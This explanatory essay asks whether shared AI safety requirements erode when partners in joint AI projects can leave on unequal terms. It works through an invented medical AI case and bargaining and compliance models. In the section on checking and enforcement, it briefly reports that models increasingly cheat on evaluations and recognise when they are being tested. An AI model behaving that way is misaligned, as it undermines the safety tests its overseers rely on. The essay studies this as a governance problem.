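# Do shared safety requirements weaken when partners in joint AI development can leave on unequal terms?

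## What it means for a shared requirement to erode

When several organisations build an AI system together, or several governments regulate AI together, they usually write down common safety requirements, such as tests a model must pass before release, thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and limits on use. In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris committing them to develop and follow common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

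In most joint arrangements, some members can leave and lose little, while others have put years of work into the arrangement. The question is whether this inequality weakens shared safety requirements over time, if so how, and when the requirements hold or tighten instead.

Suppose a cloud company, a research laboratory and a public health agency build a medical AI model together. The cloud company supplies the chips, the laboratory trains the model, and the agency supplies patient data and part of the money. They sign an agreement not to release any version that gives usable help on more than 10 of 1,000 test requests for help with dangerous pathogens. Eighteen months later, the second version gives usable help on 30. Fixing it would take four months. The cloud company has other customers waiting for its chips, and it lets its partners know that it would rather rent the chips to those customers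 than wait. The three partners meet and raise the limit to 40, though nobody has learned anything since the signing to suggest that 40 is safe.

That last step is *erosion*. A shared requirement erodes when its text or application becomes less strict after the partners have agreed on it, without new evidence that the lower level of strictness is safe enough.

"Specification erosion" is not an established term, so the evidence has to come from several fields that mostly don't cite one another. Scholars of international relations study "norm erosion", and *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, finds that they often reach competing conclusions because some measure a norm's legal form, some measure compliance and some measure how far states agree on it. Students of organisations use Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", which Willison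 (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, summarises as the habit that forms when an organisation ignores a safety protocol and gets away with it. Modellers of feedback systems write of "eroding goals", where people close the gap between performance and target by lowering the target instead of raising performance. isee systems' *Drifting Goals* (2016) traces the formal description to Peter Senge's 1990 book, and The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* points out that the loop can also run upwards, with every target met leading to a higher one. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises the risk of a "race to the bottom" for the network of government AI safety institutes, in which AI developers might move to whichever jurisdiction has the weakest standards. Unlike that race, which involves separate sets of rules, erosion weakens a single set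 that everybody has signed. None of these related ideas depends on a partner's ability to leave.

### The terms

The *specification* is the set of written requirements that the joint system or its makers must meet. In the invented case, it is the release test with its limit of 10 in 1,000. The *strict partner*, here the agency, wants a more demanding requirement than the *lax partner*, here the cloud company. These labels describe a partner's position on a particular requirement, not its character. The same agency might be the lax partner on how long the project keeps patient records.

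A partner's *exit cost* is what it would lose by leaving, and its *exit option* is what it would get elsewhere minus that cost. For the cloud company, the exit option is the rent from its next customer minus its exit cost. The laboratory's exit cost is high because it has spent two years fitting its training software to this company's chips. Exit costs also include damage to reputation. In a study of treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt finds that after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the following seven years.

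*Cancellability* is how easily a partner can end its participation or funding under the contract, the treaty or its own budget rules. For example, the cloud company might need to give 90 days' notice, while the agency might need a vote in parliament. Notice periods are a rough measure of cancellability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a four-month notice period for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so Finke argues that the signatories could still stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build. Four months would be short by diplomatic standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

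A right to leave an agreement can be easy to invoke but have severe consequences for the party that uses it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets a state withdraw when "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, which is standard arms-control wording. But a state that withdraws loses its right to AI infrastructure and faces protective action from the others if it does dangerous AI work. The drafters wanted barriers to withdrawal because one departure could start a race.

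*Dependence* is how much a partner needs the others' money, technology, data, computing power or market. The laboratory cannot train anything without the cloud company's chips, whereas the cloud company could find other customers for its machines next week. A partner that others depend on can use its option to leave to put pressure on them. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in the 1970s and 1980s. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, interprets those departures, and the threats and lost funding that went with them, as pressure on the two organisations to change. The United States later rejoined both.

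Finally, *split responsibility* means that no single partner answers for whether the whole system meets a requirement. Suppose the laboratory runs the pathogen test, the cloud company maintains the filters on the live service, and the agency vets the data. Each can truthfully report that it did its part even if the service that patients and doctors use fails the limit. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is a good reason to share the work, but it leaves open who answers for the result. Plant engineers face this difficulty too. *What was Said, What was not Said* (Jahanian, 2025) discusses both how to write the safety requirements document for a plant's automatic protection systems and who should own it.

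### Four things that look like erosion

If the partners had written 40 into their first contract, the requirement would have been *low from the start*, and nothing would have eroded. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out a standard explanation for low starts, drawn from the work of the political scientist Arild Underdal. It holds that when every party must consent, and each goes its own way if there is no agreement, the parties end up with what the least enthusiastic of them will accept. That party sometimes accepts more, for instance in return for a *side payment*, meaning money, work or access given to a partner for accepting a requirement.

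A requirement that was weak from the start can have a perfect compliance record. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district with no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but she has not checked whether her own orchestras switched to easier pieces. For treaties, the counterpart to the difficulty of the pieces is *depth*, which is how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. Similarly, a model that passes its release test every time may be very safe, or the test may be easy.

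A *justified revision* also loosens the written requirement. If careful trials showed that the answers in those 30 cases gave a novice nothing beyond what a school textbook offers, raising the limit would be sensible. Partners can try to agree beforehand on what would justify a change. Finke calls this a "relaxation condition", and the cap rises when the parties establish that it holds. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions under which the whole agreement lapses. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, and that the conditions easiest to verify tend to be poor measures of the actual risk. A revision that cites new evidence may therefore still be erosion, depending partly on who produced the evidence and whether it appeared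 before or after a partner threatened to leave.

A *breach* leaves the requirement unchanged. If the laboratory quietly ships the version that failed 30 times, the limit is still 10 and the laboratory has broken it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written from the standpoint of a watchdog group, the Midas Project, sorts company failures into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. Her example of ignoring is xAI, whose policy barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing that policy, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. This was one company's own rule, so it is not a case of shared erosion. But xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was built for coding. If partners in a joint project accepted that reading for the next coding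 model and the one after, the requirement would have narrowed even though its wording stayed the same.

It is unclear how much such arguments about scope matter. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) compared six norms, including the ban on torture and the moratorium on commercial whaling, and found that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute their core claims and to stay robust when the dispute is only about how they apply. This finding may not apply to a numerical safety limit, because two or three exemptions can exclude most of the cases the limit was meant to cover.

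The last thing that can be mistaken for erosion is *break-up*. If the cloud company leaves, no shared requirement remains that could weaken or strengthen. In Helfer's account, exit differs from breach because it is lawful and public. Iceland withdrew from the whaling convention in 1992 and founded a rival commission with other pro-whaling states, and several countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, left the League of Nations. The more interesting case for erosion is a partner that could leave but stays on new terms.

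### Where the weakening happens

Partners can weaken a requirement when they *set* it. Most weakening at this stage is a low start in the sense above, since nobody has agreed to anything yet. It becomes erosion when the partners already have a common text and write a weaker successor, such as a contract for the next model that permits 40 where the old one permitted 10. Successive drafts of a first text are a borderline case. They can clearly show a lax partner's influence, but a proposal that one side never accepted was not a shared requirement.

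Partners can also weaken a shared requirement by revising it. It is puzzling how this could happen if the contract requires unanimity for any change, since the agency can then refuse the new limit forever. Hovi and Sprinz stress that unanimity strongly favours the strict side once a rule exists, because the most enthusiastic party then has the final word, which belonged to the least enthusiastic party before the rule was adopted. Their example is the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member could have blocked them at the outset, but none could lift them alone afterwards.

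The limit in the invented case could move because the strict side's advantage depends on what happens if the partners fail to agree. Hovi and Sprinz note that this advantage holds when the old rule continues and vanishes when the parties act separately instead. A believable threat to leave replaces the first situation with the second. The agency thought it was choosing between 40 and 10, but finds that it is choosing between 40 and no project. If erosion through unequal exit is real, this is probably its main mechanism. It also implies that the same unanimity rule should protect a requirement quite well wherever the lax partner would lose a lot by leaving.

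The third place a requirement can erode is in *checking and enforcing*. The limit stays at 10, but the testers get three days instead of three weeks, or the laboratory begins to count vague answers as unusable. Split responsibility matters most here, because each partner sees only its own part of the shortfall. A requirement can also lose force at this stage without any partner deciding to weaken it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on their evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A test from last year may therefore catch less this year even if its wording has not changed. Partners who know this and keep the old test because a better one would delay the release are letting the requirement erode.

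### What would count as evidence

A convincing case needs a dated text of the partners' original requirement and evidence that a later text or later practice was less strict. It also needs a partner that was able to leave and some reason to think that the requirement would otherwise have held.

Well-known examples can fail this test. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause development from its safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier and later texts are both public. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, a designer of the policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" the old version created to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. But Anthropic wrote the policy alone, and no partner was threatening to leave it. The episode is evidence about competition between companies,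 which can weaken a rule even without a joint project.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because nobody can observe how the project would have gone if the cloud company had had no other customers. Downs and colleagues have the same problem measuring the depth of a treaty, and they suggest two admittedly crude substitutes: the situation at the time of signing, or the trend in the years before. For a safety requirement, there are sometimes better comparisons. One is a second requirement in the same contract that the lax partner didn't mind. If the pathogen limit loosened after the threat but the privacy rules did not change, general fatigue with the contract is a poor explanation. Another is a similar project that no member could leave, if one can be found.

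No single kind of source supplies all of this. A formal model can show that a threat to leave would loosen a requirement under stated assumptions, and which assumption the result depends on, but not how often the assumptions are true. Experiments can give an exit right to some groups and not others at random, which is the cleanest way to isolate a cause, but participants usually play for small sums over an hour or two. Statistics on treaties and standards bodies cover real stakes and many cases, but the members chose which agreements to enter, which makes causes harder to isolate. Case histories give the order of events and sometimes the motives, but only for a few projects that historians picked because something memorable happened. Documents establish the wording and the date, but they seldom record what a partner threatened before the wording changed.

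## Bargaining models of how strict a shared standard will be

In the invented medical AI project, the cloud company told its partners that it had other customers, and the release limit went from 10 to 40. Bargaining models can show how far a threat like that should move a requirement, and when it should have no effect. They represent the possible levels of the requirement as points on a line and predict which point the parties would agree on.

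For now, we leave out the laboratory and consider bargaining only between the agency (A, the strict partner) and the cloud company (B, the lax partner). Let *s* be the strictness of the shared requirement, from 0 (no requirement) to 1 (everything the agency would like). In arbitrary units, the agency gets 10*s* from the project and the cloud company gets 10(1 − *s*), so whatever one gains from a change in strictness, the other loses. We also assume for now that neither can pay the other.

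### Nash bargaining and hold-up

The standard tool is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The *disagreement point* is what each party receives while there is no agreement. A party's gain from a deal is what it receives under the deal minus what it receives at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains.

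Nash showed that choosing the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. First, the parties never settle on a deal when another would suit both better. Second, parties in identical positions get the same. Third, the deal stays the same if one party's benefits are measured in different units. Fourth, it stays the same if options the parties would not have chosen anyway are removed.

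Suppose each partner receives 4 while they disagree. At *s* = 0.5 each gets 5 from the project, so each gains 1 and the product is 1. At *s* = 0.45 the agency gains 0.5 and the cloud company 1.5, and the product is only 0.75. The best value is 0.5. For any disagreement payoffs dA and dB, the task is to maximise

(10*s* − dA) × (10(1 − *s*) − dB),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

*s* = 1/2 + (dA − dB)/20.

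Now suppose the agency's 4 came from licensing its patient records to another developer, which it could do whenever the project stalled. The agency then spends a year converting the records to a format that only this project's software can read. The other developer no longer has any use for them, so dA falls to 0 while dB stays at 4. By the formula, *s* falls to 0.3. (At 0.5 the product of the gains is now 5 × 1 = 5, and at 0.3 it is 3 × 3 = 9.) It falls even though the agency and the cloud company each care about pathogens exactly as much as before and nobody has learned anything about what is safe.

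This is *hold-up*, in which one partner uses the other's sunk investment to get better terms. The result is erosion, which leaves the agency with 3, less than the 4 it had before it converted anything. An agency that foresaw this would refuse to convert the records or would demand some protection first.

One protection is a clause that keeps the project running under the old limit during any dispute. Each partner's disagreement payoff is then the 5 it already gets, and *s* stays at 0.5 however much the agency has sunk. Hovi and Sprinz attribute this advantage to the strict side under unanimity. It lasts only as long as the lax partner cannot stop the work.

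### Income during a dispute and the value of leaving

In the example so far, the cloud company collects its 4 during the dispute, perhaps by renting out idle chips by the week. But often it could collect that money only by leaving for good. The two cases look alike, but a modeller who confuses them will get the wrong answer.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected Nash's formula to models in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties might want to settle because they are impatient or because the talks could collapse at any moment. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, provided the modeller has chosen the right disagreement point. For impatient parties, that point is what they receive while still talking, and the value of leaving only sets the minimum a party will accept.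 This is the *outside-option principle*. As Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) put it in *An outside option experiment*, outside options don't affect the final deal unless a bargainer would otherwise go elsewhere.

Suppose a cloud company and an agency both receive nothing while they bargain. They settle at *s* = 0.5, and each gets 5. The company then announces that it could move permanently to a customer worth 4. The agency can ignore this, because the company would be giving up 5 to get 4. If the customer is worth 7, the company would leave at *s* = 0.5, so the agency has to offer it 7 but no more, which means *s* = 0.3. A modeller who had entered the 7 as a disagreement payoff would have predicted *s* = 0.15, and entering the 4 the same way would have predicted that even this empty threat lowers *s*.

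So two projects in which the cloud company has an alternative "worth 4" can end up with different limits. Exit should also matter only past a threshold, which is the more useful consequence for studying erosion. The company's alternatives could improve for years without affecting the limit, until they are worth more than 5. Each further unit then lowers the strictness by 0.1, twice the rate in Nash's formula. A historian who saw that the limit did not respond to the early, weak alternatives could wrongly conclude that exit never mattered.

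Talks that might collapse without the negotiators choosing it are an exception. Suppose that each month of disagreement brings some chance that the cloud company's board cancels the project, whatever its negotiators want. Nash's formula should then include the payoffs each side would get after a collapse. If the company would get 4 and the agency nothing, *s* falls to 0.3 again, even though the company would never choose to leave for 4. Whether a modest exit option is harmless therefore depends partly on who controls the decision to leave, which outsiders rarely know.

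### What changes when partners can pay each other

In the example, the partners' benefits always add up to 10, so no level of strictness is better for them jointly. If the agency instead gets 14*s* while the cloud company still gets 10(1 − *s*), the total is 10 + 4*s*, which is highest at *s* = 1. If the partners can pay each other, they will choose full strictness and bargain over how to split the resulting 14 units. Their disagreement payoffs of 4 each leave 6 units to share equally, so each ends up with 7. To reach that split, the agency pays the company 7.

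If the hold-up is repeated and the agency's disagreement payoff falls to 0, the requirement stays at 1. The company's stronger position instead raises the agency's payment from 7 to 9, leaving the agency with 5 and the company with 9.

Side payments don't guarantee a strict standard, though. If the company's benefit were 14(1 − *s*) and the agency's 10*s*, the joint total would be highest with no requirement, and the company would pay the agency to drop it. The total also counts only the partners' benefits. Patients and people who might be exposed to a pathogen don't take part in the bargain, so the partners can agree on a level that suits them both but is still dangerous.

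Governments that buy weapons together face a version of this problem. Kanniainen and Lehtonen (2020), in *Cooperative Procurement in Building National Defence*, model two countries that would get a lower price by buying together, but one prefers a sophisticated version of the product and the other a basic one. If they choose the sophisticated version, the country that prefers the basic one is in a strong position to demand a payment, because it gives up more by taking part. The payment must be at least as large as its loss from joining and no larger than the other country's gain. If the gain is 5 and the loss is 3, any payment from 3 to 5 works. If the loss is 6, no payment works and the countries buy separately.

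Kanniainen and Lehtonen use the model to explain why joint purchases are rare. They found only 11 recent European initiatives for major equipment, of which three had been cancelled. In the Nordic purchase of NH90 helicopters, the partners' requirements differed widely. Finland wanted the helicopters for transport, Denmark for rescue and Norway for submarine hunting, while Sweden wanted all of these plus systems from its own manufacturer, Saab. Denmark dropped out, though the example doesn't show that a payment would have kept it in.

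They also consider what happens when needs change. A country whose need for the product has fallen more than its partner's gains bargaining power and has a reason to ask for a larger payment. The keener partner may pay for a while, but only up to what the arrangement is worth to it. If the strict partner is a public agency with a fixed budget, it could reach that limit early and would then have only the safety requirement left to concede.

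### Exit against veto

In the models so far, either party could leave and neither had a formal veto. Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, combines the power to leave and the power to veto in one game. The game places European integration on a line from none to the maximum, but the line could equally measure how strict a safety rule is. For example, suppose the status quo is at 0, the lax partner prefers a rule at 0.2 and the strict partner prefers one at 0.8. Each partner's loss is the distance between the actual rule and the one it prefers.

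If the lax partner has a veto and nobody can leave, the rule will be 0.4. The strict partner proposes the strictest rule the lax partner will accept. At 0.4, the lax partner is 0.2 from its preferred rule, as far as it was at 0, so it has no reason to block.

When partners can leave, the strict partner can open by proposing a standard of 0.8. The lax partner accepts or demands a veto. If it demands a veto, the strict partner either backs down to 0.4 or stays at 0.8, and then the lax partner accepts or leaves. If they split, each partner sets its own standard, so it loses nothing from a gap between the standard and its preference, but it bears a cost, such as damage to its reputation.

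The way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. Faced with 0.8, the lax partner would lose 0.6 by staying, so it stays only if leaving costs it more than 0.6. Faced with 0.4, it would lose 0.2, so it stays if leaving costs more than 0.2. The strict partner can work this out. When standing firm would drive the other side away, it compares the 0.4 it loses by backing down with what a break-up would cost it. (One line of Slapin's text puts the loss from backing down at the equivalent of 0.6. His game tree has 0.4, which is the correct distance.)

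| Lax partner's cost of leaving | A break-up costs the strict partner more than 0.4 | A break-up costs the strict partner less than 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Rule at 0.8 | Rule at 0.8 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.6 | Rule at 0.4 | Break-up |
| Below 0.2 | Break-up | Break-up |

In the top row, a lax partner that can leave only at a great loss ends up with a standard of 0.8. With a veto and no right to leave, it would have got 0.4. Slapin argues that exit rights can hurt reluctant members when leaving would mean a loss for them, because the others can tell them to accept the rule or go. This is surprising because exit rights are often thought to help such members.

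The strict partner may also offer a permanent veto in an organisation that nobody can leave, if it expects to be the lax partner on some later question. A lax partner that would lose very little by leaving might stay in return for that guarantee, and some of the break-ups in the bottom row would then become agreements on a rule of 0.4. This is how Slapin explains the budget rebate that Margaret Thatcher won from the European Community in 1984. The other members could have gone ahead without Britain, but Germany might one day want a veto on monetary union, and France one on farm subsidies. The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the losses from leaving, and a single negotiation interpreted afterwards is closer to an illustration than a test.

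Suppose the rule is 0.8 because leaving would cost the lax partner 0.7. If a rival project then opens and lowers that cost to 0.5, the table shows that the rule erodes to 0.4 or the partnership ends. The drop is this large because the strict partner in the game can offer only 0.8 or 0.4. If the partners can propose any rule, the lax partner will prefer staying to leaving at any rule up to 0.2 plus its cost of leaving, which adds up to 0.7 here. The strict partner will prefer any rule down to 0.8 minus its own cost of a break-up. If that cost is 0.35, every rule between 0.45 and 0.7 is better for both partners than breaking up, even though Slapin's game ends in a break-up in this case.

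Where they settle in that range depends on who makes the final offer. If the strict partner makes it, the rule would fall only from 0.8 to 0.7, but a lax partner making it could lower the rule to 0.45.

### When exit options are uncertain or change

Slapin assumes that both partners know how much each would lose from a break-up. In practice, a laboratory may not know how many other customers the cloud company has, and a government may not know how quickly another government could rebuild an industry that it had allowed to shrink. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, shows that this uncertainty can keep an agreement shallow from the start.

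In his model, two states choose between shallow cooperation, which produces a joint benefit of 1, and deep cooperation, which produces more but requires adjustments that are hard to reverse. Those adjustments weaken some states' outside options much more than others'. After adjusting, the states bargain over the benefits, and each receives the value of its own outside option plus half of the amount by which the joint benefit exceeds the two outside options combined.

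Suppose deep cooperation produces a joint benefit of 2, but if it fails, the adaptable state ends up at −1 and the vulnerable state at −4. Cooperation is worth 7 units more than failure, and an equal split gives each state 3.5 more than it would get if cooperation failed. The adaptable state gets −1 + 3.5 = 2.5, and the vulnerable state gets −4 + 3.5 = −0.5. The vulnerable state would rather stay out, even though the joint benefit is twice that of the shallow deal. If both states knew which was vulnerable, an advance payment of 0.5 to that state would solve the problem.

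If vulnerability is private information, an adaptable state has an incentive to claim to be vulnerable, because the claim lets it avoid compensating a vulnerable partner and get compensation from an adaptable one. Unequal partners therefore can't reach the deep deal by exchanging information honestly, and they settle for the shallow one. In some cases the vulnerable state even has to pay the other to reveal that it is adaptable. Urpelainen compares this with the 1988 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, in which Canada made most of the concessions although it had more to fear from a later renegotiation. Deep cooperation can still happen if nobody tries to find out who is vulnerable, but only when adaptable states are rare enough or the damage to a vulnerable one is small.

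A requirement weakened in this way was low from the start because the partners feared it would be eroded later. The agreements most exposed to hold-up may therefore be missing from any sample of signed agreements, or appear only with weak requirements.

The argument depends on treating the outside options as disagreement points, the payoffs the states receive while they have no agreement. If the states could keep cooperating, or wait without loss, while they renegotiated, neither would leave for −1 or −4. By the outside-option principle, they would split the 2 units equally, and the vulnerable state would have little to fear. Urpelainen's assumption fits a trade war, where both sides suffer until the dispute ends, but it fits a safety agreement only if the dispute itself stops the work that the more dependent partner has already invested in.

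Letting an independent body decide could help, since a partner can't renegotiate what somebody else carries out. Urpelainen is cautious about this remedy because national governments must still carry out most rules, and powerful states have found informal ways to influence even the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. When Kenya proposed federal institutions to reassure its smaller neighbours in East Africa, Uganda worried that a civil service oriented towards Nairobi would make it easier for Kenya to leave.

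Collaboration can also improve a partner's exit option. In *Partners and rivals*, Tucker (1991) considers firms that develop advanced technology together and may compete afterwards. The weaker firm learns from the stronger one, which wants to keep its lead. Let *x* be the weaker firm's capability divided by the stronger firm's. For example, if they score 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, *x* is 0.5. The stronger firm's net payoff is κ*x* − αe^*x*, where κ reflects the benefits of a capable partner and α the stronger firm's sensitivity to losing position. This payoff is highest at *x* = ln(κ/α). With κ = 2 and α = 1, the best partner for the stronger firm has about 69% of its capability. If α rises to 1.5, that falls to about 29%.

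In both of those examples, the stronger firm's net payoff is negative even with the best possible partner (about −0.6 and −1.4). This is consistent with Tucker's conclusion that the weaker firm has to compensate the stronger one, through a side payment or adjusted terms. If the weaker firm is also the strict partner and has no money to spare, it could offer a looser requirement instead of a payment.

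In a project that spreads know-how, the junior partner becomes better able to leave the longer it stays, whereas the agency in the hold-up example becomes easier to exploit the longer it invests. Both can happen in the same project, for instance if the cloud company learns how to train medical models while the agency converts its records. In that case, a partner's ability to leave without much loss at signing is a poor predictor of its ability to do so three years later.

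### Why long-lasting rules take longer to agree

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that the longer a deal will last, the more it is worth holding out for good terms. This is a drawback for a strict partner who might hope to avoid repeated bargaining by signing one long-term agreement.

He also puts the deal on a line from 0 to 1, where one state's benefit is *z* and the other's is 1 − *z*. Only two deals are available, *x* and *y*, and each state prefers a different one. Both bear a cost for every year without an agreement, and the one that gives in first gets its less preferred deal. In a later phase they may be tempted to cheat, but when neither deal is enforceable there is no point in bargaining seriously at all. If both are enforceable and the dispute isn't settled at once, the expected delay is

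(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no agreement and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, *x* = 1, *y* = 0, both costs are 5 and *r* is 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year. With a discount rate of 2% it would be five. Patient states count more years of benefit from the better deal, and they also mind a year's delay less.

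The costs in this model are the costs of having no agreement, so they resemble the disagreement point more than the exit option. A state with a lower cost can wait longer. Fearon calculates how long states would wait when each knows its own cost, which lies between 1 and 2, but not the other's. At the same 10% discount rate, a state with a cost of 1.2 would hold out for about 11 years before giving in, and a state with a cost of 1.8 would hold out for little more than a year.

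These delays depend heavily on the restriction to two deals. Fearon acknowledges that in the usual models, states agree immediately when they know each other's costs and can offer any compromise. When they don't know each other's costs, the theory allows for both quick agreement and long standoffs. Compromises are easy to think of for a numerical limit such as 10 in 1,000, so his mechanism probably applies more to indivisible questions, such as whether an outside inspector may stop a release.

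Where it does apply, it gives the strict partner an awkward choice about how long a requirement should last. A one-year requirement should be easier to agree on because less is at stake, but the partners will have to renegotiate it every year, and each time the lax partner can draw on any alternatives it has found in the meantime. A ten-year requirement is renegotiated less often, but the partners may spend a long time without any requirement while they argue about it.

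### A jointly owned AI can change priorities without any threat to leave

A lax partner's influence might also grow under an agreement that nobody can leave. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent, such as an AI system, that acts for several owners with different aims. They show that giving each owner's interests a fixed weight from the start is inefficient when the owners disagree about what will happen.

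In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan beforehand, although one of them will get nothing. No robot that gives their interests fixed weights can carry out that plan.

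More generally, an efficient agent multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the agent then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the weights to 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob. In a joint AI project, the agency might have put the chance of a year without an accident at 40% and the cloud company at 80%. If the year passes without an accident, the agency's weight falls from a half to a third, and the system gives more priority to what the company wants.

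Any loosening that follows is hard to classify. Part of it might be a justified revision, because an accident-free year is evidence about risk. But the agency also loses influence over the system's aims, which doesn't mean it was wrong about the danger, and the observation that reduces its influence could be unrelated to safety. The agency agreed to this in advance and expected to benefit. Critch and Russell assume that the owners choose the agent's whole policy at the beginning, knowing each other's beliefs, so nobody threatens anybody later. A lax partner may therefore gain influence during a project without using an exit option.

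### A strict partner that can leave

In these models, exit can make the shared standard stricter or laxer, depending on which partner can leave more easily. Only the lax partner has the right to leave in Slapin's game, and accounts in this field usually assume the same, but the calculations also work for the strict partner. If the agency receives 4 while the partners disagree and the cloud company receives nothing, Nash's formula gives *s* = 0.7. If both receive nothing during the dispute but the agency could take its records to another project worth 7 to it, the outside-option principle also gives 0.7. Among the rules on Slapin's line that both sides prefer to a break-up, the lowest is 0.8 minus the strict partner's loss from a break-up. If that loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the lowest acceptable rule rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

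Unequal exit terms should therefore move a requirement towards the level preferred by whichever partner has the better alternative, and a strict partner able to leave should raise it. Partners that want a stricter requirement can get a similar effect by excluding the reluctant one. In *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation*, Slapin (2009) adds exclusion to exit and voice as a separate source of power. The 2007 draft of this paper cites an earlier analysis of the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty revision. France and Germany threatened to leave Britain out of it, and Thatcher accepted majority voting on the internal market.

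The threat works only if the lax partner would lose enough from a break-up. Suppose a break-up would be as bad for the cloud company as a rule 0.1 away from its preferred point on Slapin's line, and as bad for the agency as a rule 0.2 away from its own. The company will accept nothing above 0.3 and the agency nothing below 0.6, so they part. The company then runs its own service at 0.2. The agency has not compromised, but patients who use that service have less protection than they would have under a shared rule of 0.3.

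This symmetry makes the exit explanation easier to test. If partners tire of demanding rules, requirements should loosen regardless of who can leave. If exit options are the cause, the limit should loosen after the cloud company finds a better customer and tighten after the agency finds another supplier of chips. An alternative too poor to be worth taking should have little effect on the limit. In projects where the partners can pay each other, a change in exit options might alter only the budget and not the wording of the requirement.

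## Models of whether partners keep to a standard they could leave

Bargaining settles which limit the partners write down, but they still have to do the safety work needed to meet it. In the medical AI project, each of the three partners does part of that work, and none can observe what the others do. They can all see how many dangerous answers doctors report each quarter, but that number depends partly on luck.

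### Slippage and punishment

*Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) models this problem for the member states of a federation. Each of the *N* members neglects a share *x* of its duties, from 0 (full compliance) to 1. A unit of effort lowers the payoff of the member that makes it by 1 and raises every member's payoff, including its own, by α. Since α is below 1, each member would rather leave the effort to the others. As long as *N*α is above 1, all members do better if everybody complies than if nobody does.

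The members see only a signal, which is the square of their total neglect with random noise added. The noise is equally likely to take any value between −*m* and *m*. Because the total is squared, small lapses barely change the signal. When the signal passes a threshold, the members retaliate by neglecting their duties towards one another, and each loses *Q*. The weight they give to the next period relative to the current one is δ.

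A member that neglects slightly more gains 1 − α per unit now. It also raises the chance of retaliation by *Nx*/*m* per unit, and retaliation costs it δ*Q* in today's terms. It stops where the gain equals the expected cost, which gives

*x* = *m*(1 − α) / (*N*δ*Q*).

Bednar calls this slippage. It never reaches zero, because at full compliance a tiny lapse has no visible effect.

Suppose there are three partners, with α = 0.55, δ = 0.75 and *m* = 1. If *Q* is 2, each neglects 10% of its duties. If *Q* is 1, each neglects 20%, so halving the punishment doubles the slippage. It also makes punishment more common. If the partners retaliate whenever the signal exceeds 1, the most that noise alone could produce, the chance of retaliation in any period rises from 4.5% to 18%. (The example in Bednar's draft has noise between −1 and 1 but enters *m* = 2. With *m* = 1 its slippage would be 1/18 instead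 of 1/9.)

An exit option limits how large *Q* can be, because a member will leave if staying for the punishment is worse. Suppose 2 is the harshest punishment available. Over its whole life, the project is then worth 6.07 to each partner, after subtracting the expected cost of retaliation. At the moment retaliation begins, it is worth 2 less, or 4.07. The value of leaving for good determines what happens:

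| Value of leaving | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 4.07 | The punishment of 2 works, and slippage is 10% |
| 4.07 to 4.54 | The partners have to soften the punishment, and slippage rises to as much as 19% |
| 4.54 to 6.07 | No punishment keeps the partners both in the project and reasonably compliant, so it breaks up |
| Above 6.07 | The partners are better off apart |

Softening the punishment stops helping at 4.54, because the extra slippage then does more harm than the milder punishment prevents. A partner whose exit option is worth 5 ends up with 5, but would have had 6.07 if nobody could leave. Bednar's main result is that an exit option worse than a working union can still harm the member that holds it. When a union is worth more to its members than leaving, she recommends that they make exit as unattractive as they can.

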